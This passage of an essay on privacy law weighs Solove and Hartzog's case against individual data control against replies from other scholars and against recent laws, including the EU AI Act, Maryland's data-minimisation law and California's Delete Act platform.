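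Jack Balkin, the Yale professor best known for the proposal, replied in 2020 that directors may pursue profit only within the law, so a legal duty to users would take priority. He also meant fiduciary duties to work alongside competition law and other reforms. His reply addresses the conflict between duties better than it addresses the business model. A duty of loyalty would help users little if it allowed advertising that exploits what a company knows about them, and if it forbade such advertising, it would in effect ban a line of business, which lawmakers might as well do explicitly. Solove and Hartzog cite Balkin's reply but not Khan and Pozen's article, and they do not explain how a loyal social network would make money.

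The charge of paternalism applies to the whole programme. Hendrix asked Hartzog who would decide what is good for society, and Hartzog conceded that a healthy distrust of policymakers is one of the better parts of the control model. He wants lawmakers to start from values that existing laws serve, such as honesty, equality and free expression. They would set baseline protections for everyone and leave people free to make their own choices beyond those.

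This is a fair description of a duty of loyalty or a limit on collection. Someone who knows that no app may sell their location can still choose between apps, with less to worry about. A ban, however, takes the choice away. People who enjoy unlocking their phones with their faces would lose that option under a complete ban on facial recognition, whatever the legislators' values.

The argument about inference is a better answer to the charge of paternalism than the one Hartzog gave. Paternalism means restricting people for their own good, but a rule against the supermarket's survey restricts 100,000 respondents to protect Ana, who never agreed to anything. Even committed opponents of paternalism usually accept laws that stop people from harming others.

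### Structural rules in force by 2026

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2025. Two of them are directly relevant to this argument, and both apply even when people consent. Companies may not build facial recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately from the internet, or use biometric data, such as facial features, to infer someone's race, political opinions, religion or sexual orientation.

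Hartzog praised the Act for prohibiting software that claims to read emotions, though the ban applies only in workplaces and schools and exempts medical and safety uses. He was disappointed that the exemptions were so broad. Police may still use live facial recognition in public places for certain purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack.

In addition to its bans, the Act places duties on high-risk systems, including those that screen job applicants or decide who gets credit. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Neither the bans nor these duties would cover the supermarket's score, since it uses no biometric data and serves only marketing. A health insurer that used AI to set Ana's premium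 would fall under the high-risk rules.

Maryland has gone further on data minimisation than most American states. Its privacy law took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026. In most other states, a company may collect what it needs for the purposes stated in its privacy notice, so it can collect more by rewriting the notice. In Maryland, it may collect only what is reasonably necessary to provide a product or service the customer has asked for. Companies may handle sensitive data only when strictly necessary, and they may not sell it even with consent.

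The supermarket would struggle to justify its survey under this law, although it might argue that customers who wanted the voucher had requested the survey as a service. The law restricts scrapers less because Maryland, like other states, exempts publicly available information.

The essay cites three federal bills as evidence that lawmakers were moving towards structural rules, but all three have expired. The Data Care Act of 2021 and the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022 lapsed in January 2023, well before the essay appeared. The third bill, the Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act, included duties of loyalty and care. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced it in 2023, and it lapsed in January 2025.

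The legal scholar Jane Bambauer (2024) blames the deadlock in Washington on a conflict between people who want control over data and people who want protection only from its misuse. The 2022 bill, which got further than the other two, also ran into disputes over whether it should override state laws and whether individuals could sue. In 2025, Solove compared a federal privacy law, in remarks to Hendrix, to the football that Lucy always pulls away from Charlie Brown. He thought people should press the states for better laws instead.

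## How other scholars responded, and the case for keeping individual control

Few scholars have answered the essay directly. Its most public discussion was Hartzog's interview with Hendrix, a sympathetic reader who pressed him mainly on who gets to decide what is good for society. The privacy scholar Stav Zeitouni cites the essay in a 2026 defence of control, but wrote it for a collection about Ignacio Cofone's book *The Privacy Fallacy*. Elvy's *Privacy Law's Consent Conundrum* (2024) looks like a reply but answers a different article in the same law review, Solove's *Murky Consent* (2024). Michael Birnhack, whom Solove and Hartzog cite as a defender of control, had set out his argument by 2023, before the essay appeared. But the dispute over control is older and broader than the essay, and defenders of control have answers to most of its claims.

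### Control after collection

Birnhack's *In Defense of Privacy-as-Control (Properly Understood)* (2026) defends Westin's idea of privacy as control. In an abstract of an early draft, Birnhack (2023) joked that American privacy scholars roll their eyes at the mention of control while European ones nod. He thinks critics have mistaken consent, which is one instrument of control, for the whole idea. Consent covers the moment of collection, but companies keep and reuse data long afterwards. He therefore proposes "continuous control", which people would exercise at "data meeting points", where the law brings them back into contact with their data. A right to see one's file presumably creates such a point.

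This could help Ana, the supermarket customer who was scored as having a 60% chance of diabetes based on her purchases. If the supermarket had to show her the score and let her object to it, she would not need to guess which three products had led to it.

Birnhack also argues that the critics are wrong to conclude that the law ought to give up on control because consent fails. The failure of consent does not show that control is a bad goal, just as a rigged election does not show that people should not choose their government. Solove and Hartzog can reply that the law should not aim at what it cannot achieve. That is a sound form of argument, but it requires them to show that every version of control will fail, and most of their evidence concerns the versions that companies and legislators have tried so far.

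The complaint that critics reduce control to consent applies less to the essay, which also covers rights of access, deletion and objection. Solove and Hartzog doubt these rights because people cannot exercise them at scale. The continuous control Birnhack proposes could add to the work. If 300 companies held someone's data and each offered one meeting point a year, that person would face nearly six a week. The proposal needs a way to spare people most of these encounters.

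Third, Birnhack arranges the reasons for protecting privacy in widening circles, from the individual through social relations and the community to the state, and argues that control serves all of them. If he is right, treating privacy as a social value is no reason to demote control. There is some support for this in the essay's footnotes. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where people shared it. Solove and Hartzog list this theory among the ideas that go beyond individual control, but an earlier footnote describes it as "centered around control".

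Bougiakiotis takes a position between the two sides in *The Case for Control Without Consent in Data Privacy Law* (August 2024), which proposes abolishing consent but keeping people's rights over data that others hold. One reason is that sharing data burdens other people, as when the customers who took the supermarket's voucher exposed Ana. Hartzog made a similar complaint to Hendrix about relatives who keep taking DNA tests.

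The other reason is that privacy is a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they help to maintain it. Each customer who fills in the survey gets a voucher and barely changes the supermarket's estimates. Even perfectly rational customers would therefore fill it in, and everyone would end up more exposed. This is a better argument against consent than any of Kafka's stories, because it applies even to the calculating bargainers Posner had in mind. But it supports only half of Solove and Hartzog's conclusion. Ana exposes nobody else when she deletes her records, so the argument against consent doesn't undermine her right to delete them.

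### The sense of being in control

Zeitouni (2026), in *Information Privacy and the Critique of Control*, separates three criticisms that Solove and Hartzog tend to treat as one: that notice and choice does not work, that nobody can manage their own data in a modern digital environment, and that control should not be a central value of privacy law. Someone can accept the first without accepting the last. Zeitouni grants that consent has serious flaws but draws on psychology to argue that people need a sense of control to act autonomously, form an identity and deal with others. Control in this sense is a continuing negotiation over boundaries. For example, a person might tell a colleague about an illness and later ask them to keep it from the rest of the office.

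This challenges the essay's claim that giving people control does not empower them. If a sense of agency matters in itself, a law that protected people well but ignored their wishes would still leave them, like Kafka's K., without a say in what happens to them, even though they would be treated better.

Solove and Hartzog have a strong reply in the experiments by Brandimarte, Acquisti and Loewenstein, in which people who felt more in control disclosed more. A company could profit when people feel more in control than they are. Zeitouni would answer by combining mechanisms that support people's sense of agency with systemic protections. Where the law has already banned the most harmful uses of data, people's confidence is less misplaced and disclosing more does them less harm.

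With that addition, Zeitouni's position is close to that of Hartzog, who told Hendrix that there must be room for individual decisions above a baseline of protection. They would still disagree if, for example, a legislature could replace a little-used right of access with stricter audits that protected everyone better. Solove and Hartzog would have little reason to object, but Zeitouni would consider the loss of the right a drawback.

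### Consent that companies have to prove

Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, are as scathing about current practice as Solove and Hartzog, and write that the surveillance economy rests on "countless legal lies". But they want to keep consent rather than replace it with substantive rules, and they do not want the law to tolerate consent that is "murky", the word in Solove's title. They propose a standard of "demonstrably informed consent", under which a company would have to produce reliable evidence that a person actually understood the consequential terms. A click on "accept" would no longer be enough. The company might first test understanding with a few questions, as employers do in online ethics training. Frischmann and Rajtmajer report that their preliminary experiments show such testing is feasible.

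The proposal addresses the essay's point that people cannot learn enough to judge the risks of sharing data. At present a company loses nothing if its notice is unreadable. Under the new standard, consent based on an unreadable notice would be invalid, so the company would have to write a readable one or go without the data.

Solove and Hartzog doubt that explanation would help much, since "often no amount of education will change people's course". Frischmann and Rajtmajer could accept this and still hold that someone who understands the terms and agrees has consented, however unwisely. The dispute is then about whether some uses of data should be prohibited even when people understand and agree to them. Inference is a harder problem for Frischmann and Rajtmajer's standard, because all 100,000 customers who filled in the supermarket's survey could pass a test on its terms and their answers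 would still expose Ana.

A test at every website would also take up a lot of people's time, but companies would ask less often if each request drove customers away. Guggenberger (2024), in *Consent as Friction*, treats this effect as the purpose of the rule. He argues that strict consent requirements can make personalised advertising and other harmful businesses unprofitable, and he offers this as a pragmatic alternative to "failed notions of user control". The rule belongs to the Individual Control Model in form, because it asks each person to agree, but its effect is structural, because it changes which businesses can survive.

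### Deciding together

Two proposals keep consent but have people give it as a group. The first, Jones and Ohm's *Voting for Consent*, appeared in the same symposium as the essay. Jones and Ohm cite older work by Solove and Hartzog and agree that scholars were right to attack notice and choice. But they were impressed by the early response to Apple's tracking prompt, which they call the "Great Election of 2021". They suggest consent should work like a properly regulated vote.

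Companies could still make small changes without asking, but they would need a vote for important ones, such as a new use of personal data or a redesign that made a social network significantly more addictive. Users could also make their own proposals if enough of them signed on, much as American workers can get a union election once 30% of them ask for one.

A government agency would decide the wording of the ballot, and even the size of the type, after hearing from the parties affected. Jones and Ohm's model is California, where the attorney general must summarise each ballot initiative fairly in 100 words or fewer. The Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, could oversee the votes, and other agencies could take the lead in fields such as finance. The rules might limit how hard a company could campaign, and might let users delegate their votes to a civil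 society group.

Jones and Ohm leave open whether each vote should apply only to the person who casts it or whether the majority should decide for everyone. The answer determines where their proposal fits in the essay's scheme. If people vote only for themselves, the proposal is the Individual Control Model with a fairer form to fill in, whereas a majority vote would set a rule for all users regardless of what any one of them wants.

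A binding vote would also address the free-riding that Bougiakiotis describes. A customer who would take the supermarket's voucher, knowing that others will take it anyway, might still vote to stop the survey for everybody. But a vote among users would not help people who are not users, such as those whose photographs Clearview AI scraped, who had no account with the company.

The second proposal could include such people. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) propose "consent assemblies", modelled on the citizens' assemblies that Ireland has used to discuss abortion and same-sex marriage. A regulator or company would submit a written request describing what it wanted to do with data, why, and the likely effects. A data protection authority could then choose members by lottery so that the group resembled the affected population in age, gender and background, and perhaps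 in attitudes to privacy.

The members would hear from the industry, regulators and privacy groups before deliberating. They could agree, refuse or negotiate conditions. Kyi and colleagues propose that the members decide on one purpose at a time, such as advertising, because a separate assembly for each company would be impractical. The plan is speculative, and the researchers worked through two imagined cases, one about data for training generative AI, and had an outside expert check whether they were realistic.

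"Consent" is a loose term for this, because people the lottery doesn't select have agreed to nothing. An assembly resembles a jury or a small legislature, and its decisions would fit the Societal Structure Model if they bound companies. It is also a more definite answer than Hartzog's to Hendrix's question about who decides. The essay's two models don't specify who makes the rules, so Solove and Hartzog could adopt assemblies without changing their theory much. They object mainly to leaving each person to decide alone.

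### When the state is the danger

Decisions by communities and by officials can both harm unpopular minorities. Skinner-Thompson's *Privacy Without the State?*, another symposium paper, does not discuss the essay, but it warns that privacy scholars have at times relied too much on the state. Campaigners have persuaded many legislatures to criminalize sharing intimate images without consent, which relies on a penal system that often harms racial minorities and queer people most. Reformers put cameras on officers to reduce police violence, and so gave the police another means of surveillance. Schools trying to accommodate transgender students required officials to approve a student's identity, which further reduced the student's privacy.

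He would prefer to explore community-based remedies where they can work, but government regulation of "surveillance capitalists", the companies whose business is data about people, "seems essential" to him. His warning therefore leaves the core of the essay's proposals intact, although Solove and Hartzog might have paid it more attention, given that the file in *The Trial* belongs to a court.

The warning does help distinguish between structural rules. Data minimisation and a ban on police facial recognition both reduce the information available to the state. A rule meant to protect children online may give it more if websites respond by demanding proof of age from every visitor. Hartzog did not mention this risk when he praised age-appropriate design laws to Hendrix.

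Skinner-Thompson also points out that opponents of transgender rights now invoke privacy in their arguments. So lawmakers who base rules on society's values may choose values hostile to some of the people the rules are supposed to protect. An individual right to refuse or delete is especially useful to those people because they can use it without first persuading a majority, a legislature or an official that their fears are justified.

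### California's single deletion request

California has tried to make the right of deletion much easier to use. Its Delete Act of 2023 required the state's privacy agency to build a platform where a resident can send one deletion request to every registered data broker. Data brokers are companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. The law set January 2026 as the date for opening the platform to residents and August 2026 for brokers to start acting on requests. Brokers must also keep checking the platform and deleting new data they acquire about the same people.

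This removes most of the work that Solove and Hartzog consider impossible. A resident does not have to know which brokers exist, write to each of them or repeat the request. If a broker held Ana's purchase records, a single request would also cover her later purchases, and the broker would have no data about her to run through a model trained on other people's data. Birnhack could fairly cite the platform as a working example of control after collection.

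Like Apple's prompt, the platform depends on rules that a more powerful body has imposed on companies. Brokers must register and, starting in 2028, undergo independent audits, and they face penalties if they ignore requests. Users cannot check whether a broker has deleted their data or whether another has failed to register, so the agency has to check for them.

The platform also leaves large gaps. It does not cover the supermarket's own records about Ana, because she is a direct customer. It excludes information that the law classes as publicly available, which limits its use against scrapers that collect the kind of web data Hong and colleagues audited.

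If many people use the platform, that would count against the essay's claim that people readily give up control. Light use would be harder to interpret, because many residents may never have heard of the platform. But the reason residents don't send requests matters little for privacy law, since brokers can go on selling their data either way. A rule that let brokers sell data only about people who had asked them to would protect these residents too.
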